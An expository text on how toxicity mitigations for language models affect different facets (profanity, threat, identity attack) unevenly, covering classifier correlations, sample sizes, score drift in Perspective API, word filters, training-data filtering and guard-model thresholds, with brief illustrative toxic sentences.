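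Zhang and colleagues also estimated which words in a prompt most influenced the output. Nouns made up about a quarter of the influential words, more than any other part of speech, and some named minority groups. Short, direct clauses, including commands, were also common. This fits the idea that a prompt supplies both a target and a tone. If it names a group and sounds angry, the most likely continuation may be both an insult and an identity attack.

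The finding about wording is fairly weak, though. Nouns are common in all English text, and every complete clause has a main verb. Zhang and colleagues analysed only prompts whose continuations scored at least 0.8, so their figures don't show whether these features are rarer in prompts that lead to harmless text.

A prompt can also raise two scores when no single continuation shows both facets. Suppose a prompt describes a quarrel in a car park, and the model writes 25 continuations. In one, a driver swears about a dented door. In another, he calmly threatens to come back with a hammer. The prompt's maximum profanity and threat scores are both high, but they come from different continuations. The two facets would appear closely related in a table of expected maximum scores, even though a mitigation could remove the first continuation and leave the second.

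### Where the scores separate

Perspective API's overall toxicity score is much more sensitive to swearing than to some other kinds of toxicity. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) collected tweets from a sample of about 3,000 users and found that profanity was the strongest sign of a high score. Most tweets that scored above 0.8 were short and contained a swear word. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91. Profanity-free attacks on groups typically scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and a tweet that called people who had entered the country illegally "invaders" scored 0.47.

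Jiang and Vosoughi illustrate the low-scoring attacks with examples and don't count them, so their work doesn't show how common such tweets are.

A direct comparison of two attributes gives stronger evidence. Jin and colleagues scored GPT-HateCheck, a version of HateCheck with test sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for both toxicity and identity attack. The scores disagreed most on three kinds of non-hateful text:

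- swearing that attacks nobody, such as a crude complaint about Mondays
- reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride
- abuse of an individual for reasons unrelated to any group

All three tended to get high toxicity scores and low identity attack scores, as expected from the definitions. The identity attack score also matched the dataset's hate labels better than the toxicity score did for each of the seven groups. So the classifier can distinguish these facets to some extent. GPT-HateCheck contains, by design, more of these contrasts than an ordinary collection of tweets would.

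Dacon and colleagues' Reddit scores don't fit a single factor neatly either. Toxicity, insult and identity attack were closely correlated, as were severe toxicity, insult and obscenity, but threat was in neither group. Zhang and colleagues found that even model outputs with an overall toxicity score of at least 0.8 scored lower for threat and identity attack than for profanity and insult.

These results are compatible with a median correlation of 0.85, because a correlation over a large collection depends heavily on the difference between harmless and toxic texts. Suppose one tweet in ten is toxic. Toxic tweets average 0.6 for both profanity and identity attack, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and harmless tweets average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated.

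Over all the tweets, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.78. The difference between the groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0225 to the variance of each score and to their covariance. Variation within the groups adds 0.00625 to each variance but nothing to the covariance, so the correlation is 0.0225 / 0.02875. Among the toxic tweets alone, which are the ones a mitigation is supposed to change, the scores are uncorrelated.

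### A model with one shared part

A simple model can represent both the joint movement and the separation. It splits the score for facet *k* into two parts:

scoreₖ = *a*ₖ · *g* + *u*ₖ

The shared part, *g*, is the same for every facet and might represent general hostility. The number *a*ₖ measures how strongly facet *k* depends on it. The rest, *u*ₖ, is particular to that facet, such as an explicit promise of violence in the case of threat. (A real classifier would add up its parts before applying the sigmoid function, so this is only an approximation.)

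In an invented case, a mitigation cuts *g* from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves everything else alone.

| Facet | *a* | *u* | Score before | Score after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Threat | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 26% |

When the shared part, *g*, halved, each facet's score fell by half of the portion that came from *g*. That portion was 94% of the original score for profanity and 52% for threat, so profanity fell by 47% and threat by 26%.

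Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee equal reductions. If *g* varies from text to text while *u* is always 0.05 for profanity and 0.30 for threat, the two scores have a correlation of 1, yet halving *g* cuts profanity by a much larger percentage. The percentage depends partly on how high each score was to begin with. That doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only how the scores vary around their averages. So Lasser and colleagues' correlations don't show whether a mitigation would reduce their five attributes equally, and they provide no information about threats.

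Summarizing scores with a threshold can hide the difference. Both scores in the table started above the usual threshold of 0.5 and ended below it. The text would therefore count as no longer containing profanity or a threat, and the two mitigation results would look identical.

A mitigation can also change *u* without changing *g*. For example, replacing swear words with milder ones might remove most of what is specific to profanity but leave the hostility unchanged. Researchers can test which part has changed by targeting one facet and measuring the effect on the others.

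### Real joint toxicity and classifier overlap

The model doesn't specify what *g* consists of. It could be hostility that readers would recognize, or a tendency in how the classifier scores text. Suppose a language model used to write "I'll break your damn arm, you moron" and now writes "I'll break your arm." If the classifier's threat score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the new sentence is still just as much a threat. The score fell because the classifier had treated the swear word and the insult as signs of a threat.

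Human labels can separate these explanations. If people who read the texts also find that insults and threats occur together, at least some of the joint rise in scores is real. The most toxic comments do seem to combine several kinds of abuse. In the survey of 17,280 participants reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, every category became more common as comments became more toxic. Between comments rated slightly toxic and those rated extremely toxic, insults rose from 76% to 89%, profanity from 59% to 78%, identity attacks from 57% to 85% and threats from 30% to 59%.

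A researcher can estimate the classifier's contribution by comparing comments that have the same human threat label. For example, they could take only comments that no rater considered threatening, and compare those that raters marked as profane with those they didn't. If the average threat score is 0.15 for the profane comments and 0.05 for the others, the extra 0.10 is probably classifier overlap. Raters might have missed a few veiled threats, so it helps to use several raters.

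Human labels have a similar problem, because a rater who dislikes a comment may apply every category to it. In the same survey, LGBTQ+ participants and religious participants were each more likely than others to apply all five categories to toxic comments. Such differences between raters make labels occur together even when the comments don't contain several kinds of toxicity.

Disagreement among raters has the opposite effect, because random disagreement weakens correlations. When all five raters of a comment agreed that it was toxic, they chose exactly the same categories only 0.4% of the time. Median agreement on categories was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two facets have a true correlation of 0.8, but half of the variation in each set of labels is random noise, the measured correlation is 0.4. A researcher who compared that figure with a correlation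 of 0.8 between classifier scores would wrongly attribute the difference to the classifier.

Using more raters per text reduces noise in the labels. To keep one person's general dislike of a comment from affecting both its threat and insult labels, a researcher can ask one group only about threats and another only about insults. Both groups should see every text, including those that seem harmless overall, or polite threats will go unlabelled.

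## How to test whether every kind of toxicity has fallen

A mitigation can reduce toxicity on average but leave one kind unchanged. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each rate is the percentage of continuations that show that kind of toxicity.

| Facet | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 60% |
| Insult | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% |
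| Sexually explicit | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 40% |
| Identity attack | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 60% |
| Threat | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0% |
| Average rate | 25% | 12.2% | 12.8 points | 51% |

The average rate has halved, but the model writes threats as often as before. The average depends mostly on the common kinds of toxicity, so it would still have fallen by 47% even if threats had doubled from 5% to 10%.

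Schick and colleagues published GPT2-XL's rates for six attributes, along with their average. Two of the six, overall toxicity and severe toxicity, overlap with the others, and threats contribute only 7% of the sum of the six rates. If every other rate had halved, the average would have dropped from 39.4% to 21.0% even with threats unchanged at 16.2%.

The absolute reduction is the rate before mitigation minus the rate after, in percentage points. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the rate before. The two measures can rank kinds of toxicity differently when their starting rates differ. In the table, sexually explicit language had a larger absolute reduction than identity attacks but a smaller relative reduction.

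Absolute reductions show how many toxic texts a mitigation prevents. Relative reductions are better for comparing kinds of toxicity, because a kind that starts at 5% can't fall by 30 percentage points. But relative reductions are unreliable when the counts are tiny, since a drop from four threats to two is a 50% reduction that may be due to chance.

A simple safeguard is to report the smallest relative reduction beside the mean. Here the mean of the five relative reductions is 42% and the smallest is 0%, for threats. The smallest estimate tends to be somewhat too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance. If a mitigation truly halved each of six kinds of toxicity, and chance errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the smallest estimate would average about 40%. The smallest reduction should therefore be reported with its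 margin of error and the number of texts used to estimate it.

### How many prompts a rare facet needs

If the samples before and after a mitigation are independent, each with *n* prompts and one continuation per prompt, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With the 1,225 prompts in Schick and colleagues' test, the margin of error is about 2.9 points when both rates are near 16%, or 18% of the starting rate. When both are near 60%, it is 3.9 points, or 6.5% of the starting rate. A mitigation that cut every kind of toxicity by a tenth would therefore probably produce a clear result for overall toxicity and an inconclusive one for threats.

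In that test, a filter that blocked a list of banned words lowered the threat rate from 16.2% to 15.4%. By the formula above, the true change could be anything from a rise of 2.1 points to a fall of 3.7 points, so the result doesn't show whether the filter reduced threats.

To show that a facet stayed the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models. They decide in advance what difference would be negligible, such as one point, and then check that every plausible change is smaller than that.

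Even a real fall as large as the margin would go undetected about half the time. Researchers therefore usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a chosen size. The number of prompts needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a 10% relative fall from 16%, *p*₂ is 14.4%, so the test has to detect a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

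| Rate before | Prompts to detect a 10% relative fall | Prompts to detect a 50% relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,100 | 40 |
| 16% | 7,900 | 260 |
| 1% | 148,000 | 4,700 |

For a kind of toxicity that appears in 1% of continuations, detecting a 10% fall would take more prompts than RealToxicityPrompts contains. Choosing prompts that tend to elicit that kind raises the starting rate, so the test needs fewer prompts. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, recommended defining sub-types of toxicity and building a separate test set for each.

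### Using the same prompts before and after

Most studies run the original and the mitigated model on the same prompts, so the two samples aren't independent. A prompt that elicits a threat from one version is more likely to elicit a threat from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which removes much of the variation between prompts. In the formula for *n*, the part in square brackets becomes

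*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the results before and after. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 7,900 prompts to about 4,000.

For example, suppose 196 of 1,225 prompts elicit a threat before a mitigation and 166 do afterward. The fall is 2.4 percentage points, less than the 2.8-point margin for independent samples. But a prompt-by-prompt comparison might show that 116 prompts elicited a threat both times, 80 only before and 50 only after. If the mitigation did nothing, the 130 prompts that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 80 to 50 would happen only about 1% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that runs this calculation, known as McNemar's test. Nobody can run it from published rates alone, so researchers need to release the result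 for each prompt.

Generating several continuations per prompt also helps, because averaging their scores reduces random variation. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 answer per question to 10 lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Continuations of the same prompt aren't independent observations, so a researcher who treats 1,225 prompts with 25 continuations each as 30,625 separate tests will report too small a margin of error. On a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

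*A Calibrated Instrument* suggests comparing two samples from the same model as a check. For toxicity, a researcher could test the unmitigated model twice and calculate a "reduction" for each facet. Any reduction would be due to chance.

Testing six facets also means running six significance tests. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the usual 5% level. A researcher looking for a change in any facet should therefore use a correction such as Holm's, which Chandrahas also includes.

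The claim that all six facets fell doesn't need this correction, because it requires every test to succeed. That requirement also makes the claim hard to establish. With 80% power for each facet, the chance that all six tests succeed is 26%.

### Thresholds and maxima

A threshold can make equal changes in score look unequal. Suppose continuations are flagged at a threshold of 0.5, and a mitigation lowers every score by 0.1. If 60 of 100 continuations flagged for profanity had scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 10 of 100 flagged for threats had, flagged profanity falls by 60% and flagged threats by 10%. The order might reverse at 0.7, a threshold that some studies use. Reporting the rates at several thresholds, along with the average score for each facet, would show whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

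Counting prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation hides much of the reduction in a common kind of toxicity, and it hides more as the number of continuations per prompt grows. This happens in the earlier example, where a mitigation halved the chance of profanity in each continuation from 20% to 10%.

| Continuations per prompt | At least one with profanity, before | At least one with profanity, after | Apparent relative reduction |
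|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 93% | 7% |

For the much rarer threats in the same example, the apparent reduction is still 47% with 25 continuations. The example's figures are invented, but the problem also occurs in real measurements. *GLaM* (2021) found that Perspective API was very likely to judge at least one of 25 continuations toxic, even when the prompt had low toxicity.

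The expected maximum score can have the same problem when most prompts already produce one very high score. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test with 10 continuations per prompt, also reports the average score over all continuations. An average or a simple rate for each facet is better for comparing reductions, and the maximum can show how bad the worst outputs remain.

### When the classifier changes between tests

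Scores can also fall because the classifier has changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective API in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, whose original scores dated from September 2020 or earlier. The text was the same, but the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, even though 232 prompts had become toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored at least 0.75, about 5,000 still did.

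Scores changed more for some attributes than for others. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far, on average, scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for threat, the largest of any attribute, compared with 0.097 for overall toxicity and 0.093 for profanity. If someone compared a new model's threat rate with one published in 2020, part of the difference would come from Jigsaw's updates, and this error could be larger for threat than for profanity.

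The updates also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had tested 37 models on RealToxicityPrompts and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's release, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

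Results for mitigations were just as unstable. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, which fell to 0.236 after rescoring. A competing method with equally toxic outputs, scored in 2023, would have seemed 29% less toxic than UDDIA's published result.

Rescoring only the continuations leaves the prompts with their labels from 2020, which many studies use to group results by whether the prompt is toxic. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the newer classifier scores as harmless, so the models look safer than they would with current labels.

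The remedy is to score the prompts and the outputs of every system in a comparison, including the unmitigated model, at the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, so that others can rescore the outputs later. For benchmarks, they recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a model is added. If those scores change, every earlier model needs rescoring too. *Whispering Experts* (2024) used a different classifier because Perspective API could change without notice.

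### When one classifier selects the data and grades the result

A fixed classifier can still give misleading results if developers also use it to build the mitigation. Suppose a training set contains 100 threats, and the classifier recognizes 70 of them but misses 30 polite ones. A developer deletes the 70 and trains a new model, which writes polite threats as often as before but no longer writes any other kind. If the developer grades the output with the same classifier, threats will appear to have fallen by 100%, when they have actually fallen by 70%.

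For one of the mitigations they tested, Schick and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on 10,000 documents that Perspective API had scored below 0.25 for every attribute in their study, then used Perspective API to score the new model's outputs. This test was circular, so it couldn't detect kinds of toxicity that Perspective API had missed in the training documents, though the improvement may still have been real.

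The opposite error occurs when the classifier mistakes harmless text for toxicity, because removing that text then counts as progress. Welbl and colleagues trained models on data filtered with Perspective API and asked people to rate the outputs. After strong mitigation, the raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the remaining scores further might therefore remove more harmless mentions of gay people than attacks on them.

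Welbl and colleagues also tested a mitigation that rejected toxic continuations after the model had written them. They used a separate classifier to reject continuations and used Perspective API only to evaluate the results. That was an improvement, but they trained the separate classifier on the Civil Comments data, which has Jigsaw's labels. Two classifiers trained on the same raters' labels are likely to share some mistakes.

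Detoxify, like Perspective API, can miss politely worded threats. If both classifiers' threat scores fall, the drop probably isn't due to the design of just one of them, but both could still be missing the same polite threats. A guard model with a written rule about threats is a more independent check. When the classifiers disagree about a kind of toxicity, people need to read the texts.

### Human labels for each facet

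Human labels are the best check on any classifier, but small samples are again a problem. Schick and colleagues collected labels for 100 prompts, with three people judging each continuation. After their mitigation, the share of threat labels fell from 7.0% to 3.7%, or from 21 to 11 labels out of 300. If each prompt counts as one independent observation, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the 3.3-point drop is too small to confirm that threats fell. Overall toxicity fell from 39.0% to 19.7%, a drop much larger than its margin of about 12 points.

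Researchers can use labels more efficiently by sampling high-scoring texts at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for it, as Welbl and colleagues did. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 continuations as threats, and people label 200 of the flagged texts and 200 of the others. They find 120 threats in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one. Each labeled text represents 2.5 texts if it was flagged and 47.5 if it wasn't, so the estimated total is 300 + 95 = 395 threats. By this estimate, the classifier missed nearly a quarter of the threats. The figure of 95 is based on only two texts, so the researcher should label more of the unflagged texts before relying on it.

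### The 2026 score archive

Hartmann and colleagues scored the 5.9 million texts for their archive between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts, PolygloToxicityPrompts, the Civil Comments data and other datasets. It contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers must download the original datasets and match the records. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

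Researchers can use the archive to set thresholds for a new classifier. If Perspective API flags 3% of a dataset as threats at a threshold of 0.5, a researcher can find the Detoxify threshold that also flags 3%, and then check how often the two classifiers flag the same texts. Each facet needs its own threshold. The archived scores can't reproduce the original GPT-2 results exactly, because they come from the service as it was in 2026, and Jigsaw doesn't publish version numbers.

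The archive has scores for six of the seven main attributes, but none for sexually explicit language. It also can't supply scores for text that models write in the future.

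## Filtering words, training text and finished outputs

Many mitigations work by removing text. A developer can ban words while the model is writing, take toxic documents out of its training data, or block a finished output before a user sees it. All of these filters rely on a detector, such as a word list or a classifier, and remove only what it detects. If the detector detects swearing better than threats, the filter will usually reduce swearing more than threats.

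### Banned words

Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. A word filter sets the logit of any token that would complete a banned word to minus infinity, so that token's probability becomes zero. The probabilities of the remaining tokens all increase by the same factor.

Suppose the text so far is "Touch my bike again and I'll", and the model gives a 40% probability to a swear word, 36% to "break" and 24% to "call". If a filter bans the swear word, "break" rises to 60% and "call" to 40%. The swear word would probably have led to a threat, so the filter removes the profanity but hardly makes the sentence less threatening.

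Schick and colleagues used a list of 403 words on GPT2-XL, with the 1,225 hard prompts described earlier.

| Facet | Before | With word filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall toxicity | 61.1% | 44.5% | 27% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 31.5% | 38% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 34.8% | 35% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 15.4% | 5% |

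The fall in threats is well within sampling error, and the others are too large to be due to chance.

The pattern largely follows the contents of the list, which contains swear words, slurs and sexual terms, including "sex", "nudity" and "erotic". Slurs are common in identity attacks, but people can also attack a group without them, which may be why identity attacks fell less than profanity. Threats mostly use ordinary words. In one of Schick and colleagues' examples, GPT2-XL continued a police report by repeating "I'm going to kill you", and Perspective API scored the result 0.99 for threat. A list of obscenities wouldn't block that sentence. Adding "kill" to the list would, but it would also stop the model from writing about killing time or reporting a murder, and the model could still threaten to break someone's arm.

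Perspective API also still found profanity in about a third of the continuations, probably because the list didn't include unusual spellings and some crude expressions.

The filter looks weaker on the standard test. Gehman and colleagues applied a list of this kind to the smallest GPT-2 and counted the toxic prompts that yielded at least one toxic continuation in 25. The proportion fell only from 88% to 81%, partly because a common kind of toxicity can become rarer and still appear at least once in 25 continuations.

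Developers also use word lists to clean training data. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on C4, a large collection of web pages filtered with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. In C4, 0.6% of documents counted as toxic, against 4.3% in GPT-2's training data. Without a prompt, the C4 model was less likely than GPT-2 to write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts (16% against 33%). With a toxic prompt, the two were almost equal, at 87% and 88%. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and design, but it suggests that a model trained on word-filtered text can still learn to continue abuse.

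### Further training on clean text

Instead of banning words, a developer can score a large collection of documents with a toxicity classifier and continue training the model on the least toxic ones, still by next-token prediction. Researchers call this domain-adaptive pretraining. It changes the model's weights, so it can affect how a sentence develops as well as which words appear in it.

Two studies report results for each kind of toxicity separately. Schick and colleagues measured the share of continuations that showed each kind. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 toxic prompts in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* and reported the expected maximum score over 25 continuations.

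| Facet | Rate in Schick and colleagues | Relative reduction | Expected maximum in Cao and colleagues | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall toxicity | 61.1% → 51.5% | 16% | 0.66 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% → 42.7% | 16% | 0.24 → 0.11 | 54% |
| Profanity | 53.5% → 44.4% | 17% | 0.67 → 0.33 | 51% |
| Insult | Not scored | – | 0.48 → 0.32 | 33% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% → 30.9% | 14% | 0.41 → 0.31 | 24% |
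| Threat | 16.2% → 12.7% | 22% | 0.30 → 0.22 | 27% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% → 14.3% | 21% | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0% |

In Schick and colleagues' test, training on clean text reduced all six facets of toxicity, each by between 14% and 22%. The word filter reduced the average of the six rates more, by 31% compared with 17%, but it had no clear effect on threats. Training on clean text reduced threats by 22%, slightly more than chance would explain.

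Cao and colleagues' figures vary much more between kinds of toxicity. Profanity halved, while the identity attack score didn't change. With 10,000 prompts, sampling error is far too small to hide a similar halving in identity attacks.

Identity attacks may have fallen in only one study because the teams chose their clean text differently. Schick and colleagues kept documents that scored below 0.25 on all six of their attributes, including identity attack. For this row of the table, Cao and colleagues rescored continuations that Gehman and colleagues had released, from a model trained on about 150,000 documents chosen only for low overall toxicity. A document that politely disparaged immigrants might have passed that test, and training on it would not have taught the model to avoid attacking them.

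This explanation is an inference that neither paper tested, and there is good reason to doubt it. Gehman and colleagues took the least toxic 2% of the collection, in which no document scored above 0.032. The polite attacks on groups that Jiang and Vosoughi found on Twitter typically scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so the 2% would have included few texts like them.

The "before" figures are also a problem, because Cao and colleagues took them from GPT-2 large, while Gehman and colleagues had trained the smallest GPT-2. If the small model attacked groups more often to begin with, clean text could have reduced its identity attacks without the table showing it. Gehman and colleagues found that the small and medium versions were about equally toxic overall, which makes a big difference less likely, but they didn't compare identity attacks. A fair test would train one model on each selection of documents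 and use the same prompts for both.

Gehman and colleagues suggested future work on whether some kinds of toxicity are harder for a model to forget. These two studies don't settle that question, because identity attack was the hardest kind to reduce in one and among the easiest in the other.

A developer can also remove toxic documents from the training data. Welbl and colleagues did this with C4, removing every document above a chosen toxicity score. The strictest version, with a limit of 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 41%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly matching a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues report only overall toxicity, so their results don't show whether threats fell as much as swearing.

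### Rewriting the training text

Deleting toxic documents also removes any useful material in them. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote toxic texts and trained models on the new versions.

Their method prompts a language model to rewrite a toxic text acceptably. A much smaller model, which they trained on hate speech, runs alongside it. Before each token, a program compares the two models' probabilities and lowers the logits of the tokens to which the hate speech model gives the highest probabilities. It suppresses more tokens, and does so more strongly, when the two models differ more. The program produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original.

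Shao and colleagues then trained GPT2-XL on 640 rewritten texts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and tested it with prompts on the same subjects. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 54% to 18%, while the best earlier method they tested lowered it to 42%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 55% to 20%. It also fell for prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts hadn't covered, from 40% to 19% for GPT2-XL.

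These results are for overall toxicity, and the categories are groups of people, not facets. Detoxify returns separate scores for insult, threat and obscenity, but Shao and colleagues don't report them for the trained models. They counted certain words in GPT2-XL's output before and after training, and found 30% to 40% fewer afterwards. But they chose those words because they were prominent in the original hate speech, and the list includes "just", "think" and "love", so the count is weak evidence about profanity.

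Their published examples suggest that the facets may not all improve together. One original text used a slur to say that Jewish people were in charge, and the rewritten version says "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. In another text, a wish to stab a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly", which is vaguer but still menacing. A third text complained that foreigners were infuriating, and its rewrite says the opposite, that they "just don't bother me".

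Detoxify helped choose the rewritten texts and also graded the trained models, so it could have missed, both times, claims like the one about Jewish people taking control. The large fall in toxicity may be real for slurs and open abuse, but it is weak evidence that politely worded attacks also fell.

### What a classifier misses, the model learns

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a filtered model keeps the kinds of toxicity its classifier misses. They studied a company that trains a chatbot on conversations it can't fully trust. In one experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 2 Chat on 22,000 exchanges, a tenth of which had toxic replies. The toxic replies agreed with a hateful remark, gave a biased opinion about a person or group, or ignored signs that the user was in distress. These categories allow a comparison between kinds of toxicity,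 though they differ from the six facets used elsewhere.

After this training, 59.6% of the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were toxic, compared with 13.1% for a chatbot trained only on harmless exchanges. Deleting the exchanges that a classifier flagged lowered the rate only to 51.7% with Perspective API, 53.0% with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and 44.1% with a classifier the researchers had built from Llama 2 Chat.

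Replacing each flagged reply with a polite stock answer worked much better, cutting the overall rate to about 14% with either commercial classifier. The rate for each kind of toxicity depended on the classifier's recall, the share of real cases it detects.

| Kind of toxic reply | Perspective API's recall | Toxic replies afterwards | OpenAI's recall | Toxic replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
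| Agreeing with a hateful remark | 84% | 5.7% | 70% | 16.6% |
| Biased opinion | 51% | 11.5% | 84% | 4.3% |
| Ignoring distress | 20% | 28.8% | 37% | 21.5% |

For each kind, the classifier with the higher recall produced the safer chatbot. The overall rates, 13.7% with Perspective API and 14.4% with OpenAI's endpoint, are nearly identical and reveal none of this. (The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that graded the replies missed about 40% of toxic ones in a separate test.)

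Cheruvu and colleagues then added a round of preference training, which makes the stock answer more likely and the flagged reply less likely. To see how much bias the combined method could tolerate, they lowered the classifier's recall for one kind of toxicity at a time.

| Recall for the chosen kind | Agreeing with a hateful remark | Biased opinion | Ignoring distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46.0% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
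| 25% | 37.6% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| 45% | 28.3% | 10.4% | 8.2% |

Each figure is the overall rate of toxic replies when the classifier was poor at detecting the kind of toxicity named at the top of the column. Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that their method tolerates extreme bias. This is fair for two of the columns, where the overall rate stayed close to 13.1% or below it, but generous for agreement with hateful remarks, the most common kind. There, with a recall of 15%, the overall rate was closer to the undefended rate than to the safe one.

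Even the low figures could include a high rate for one kind, because they cover all kinds together. Cheruvu and colleagues' rates by kind imply that about 27% of the test messages concerned distress. If the chatbot answered all the others safely, an overall rate of 9.8% would mean toxic replies to about 36% of the messages about distress. The actual figure may be much lower.

### Blocking finished outputs

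A filter on finished outputs leaves the language model unchanged. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, describes how guard models can check a user's prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the user receives it. Some guard models also identify the kind of harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that classifies a text as safe or unsafe and labels it with whichever of 14 harm categories apply.

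If the guard gives each category *k* a score *s*ₖ, an operator can set a separate threshold *τ*ₖ for each and use the rule

block the output if *s*ₖ ≥ *τ*ₖ for at least one category *k*

An output must therefore pass every test, so in principle a high profanity score can't hide a threat. But the rule depends on how well each threshold is set. Suppose an operator sets the thresholds for insult and profanity at 0.5 but mistakenly sets the one for threat at 0.9. The scores below are invented.

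| Output | Insult | Threat | Profanity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move your damn car, you moron, or I'll break your nose" | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.40 | Blocked as an insult |
| "Kindly return the money by Friday, or I shall be obliged to break your fingers" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | Released |
| "Holy shit, you passed, I'm so proud of you" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | Blocked as profanity |

The filter releases the polite threat and blocks the congratulations. This mistake is easy to overlook because the filter still blocks the rude threat, which exceeds the insult threshold. Most threats in the Wikipedia comments were also insults, so an operator who tested the filter on typical threats would see it block most of them. A better test would include threats with no insult or swear word, which the filter would let through.

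Operators have a reason to choose high thresholds. If a filter checks for six categories, and each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, the filter blocks about 11% of harmless outputs, assuming the errors are independent. Raising every threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more toxic outputs through, and the increase may be much larger for some categories than for others.

Current guard models detect some kinds of harm much better than others. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of such systems, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of hate speech and 80% of sexual content. OpenAI's moderation endpoint did better on hate speech (76%) than on sexual content (68%), while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on its strict setting, detected 85% of hate speech and 100% of sexual content. The part of the test that used model outputs contained no hate speech, so these figures probably come from user prompts and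 may not apply exactly to a filter on outputs.

A system can generate another output instead of refusing to answer. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, they returned the lowest-scoring one. This reduced the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation among 25 samples from 87% to 31%, a larger reduction than with their strictest training-data filter.

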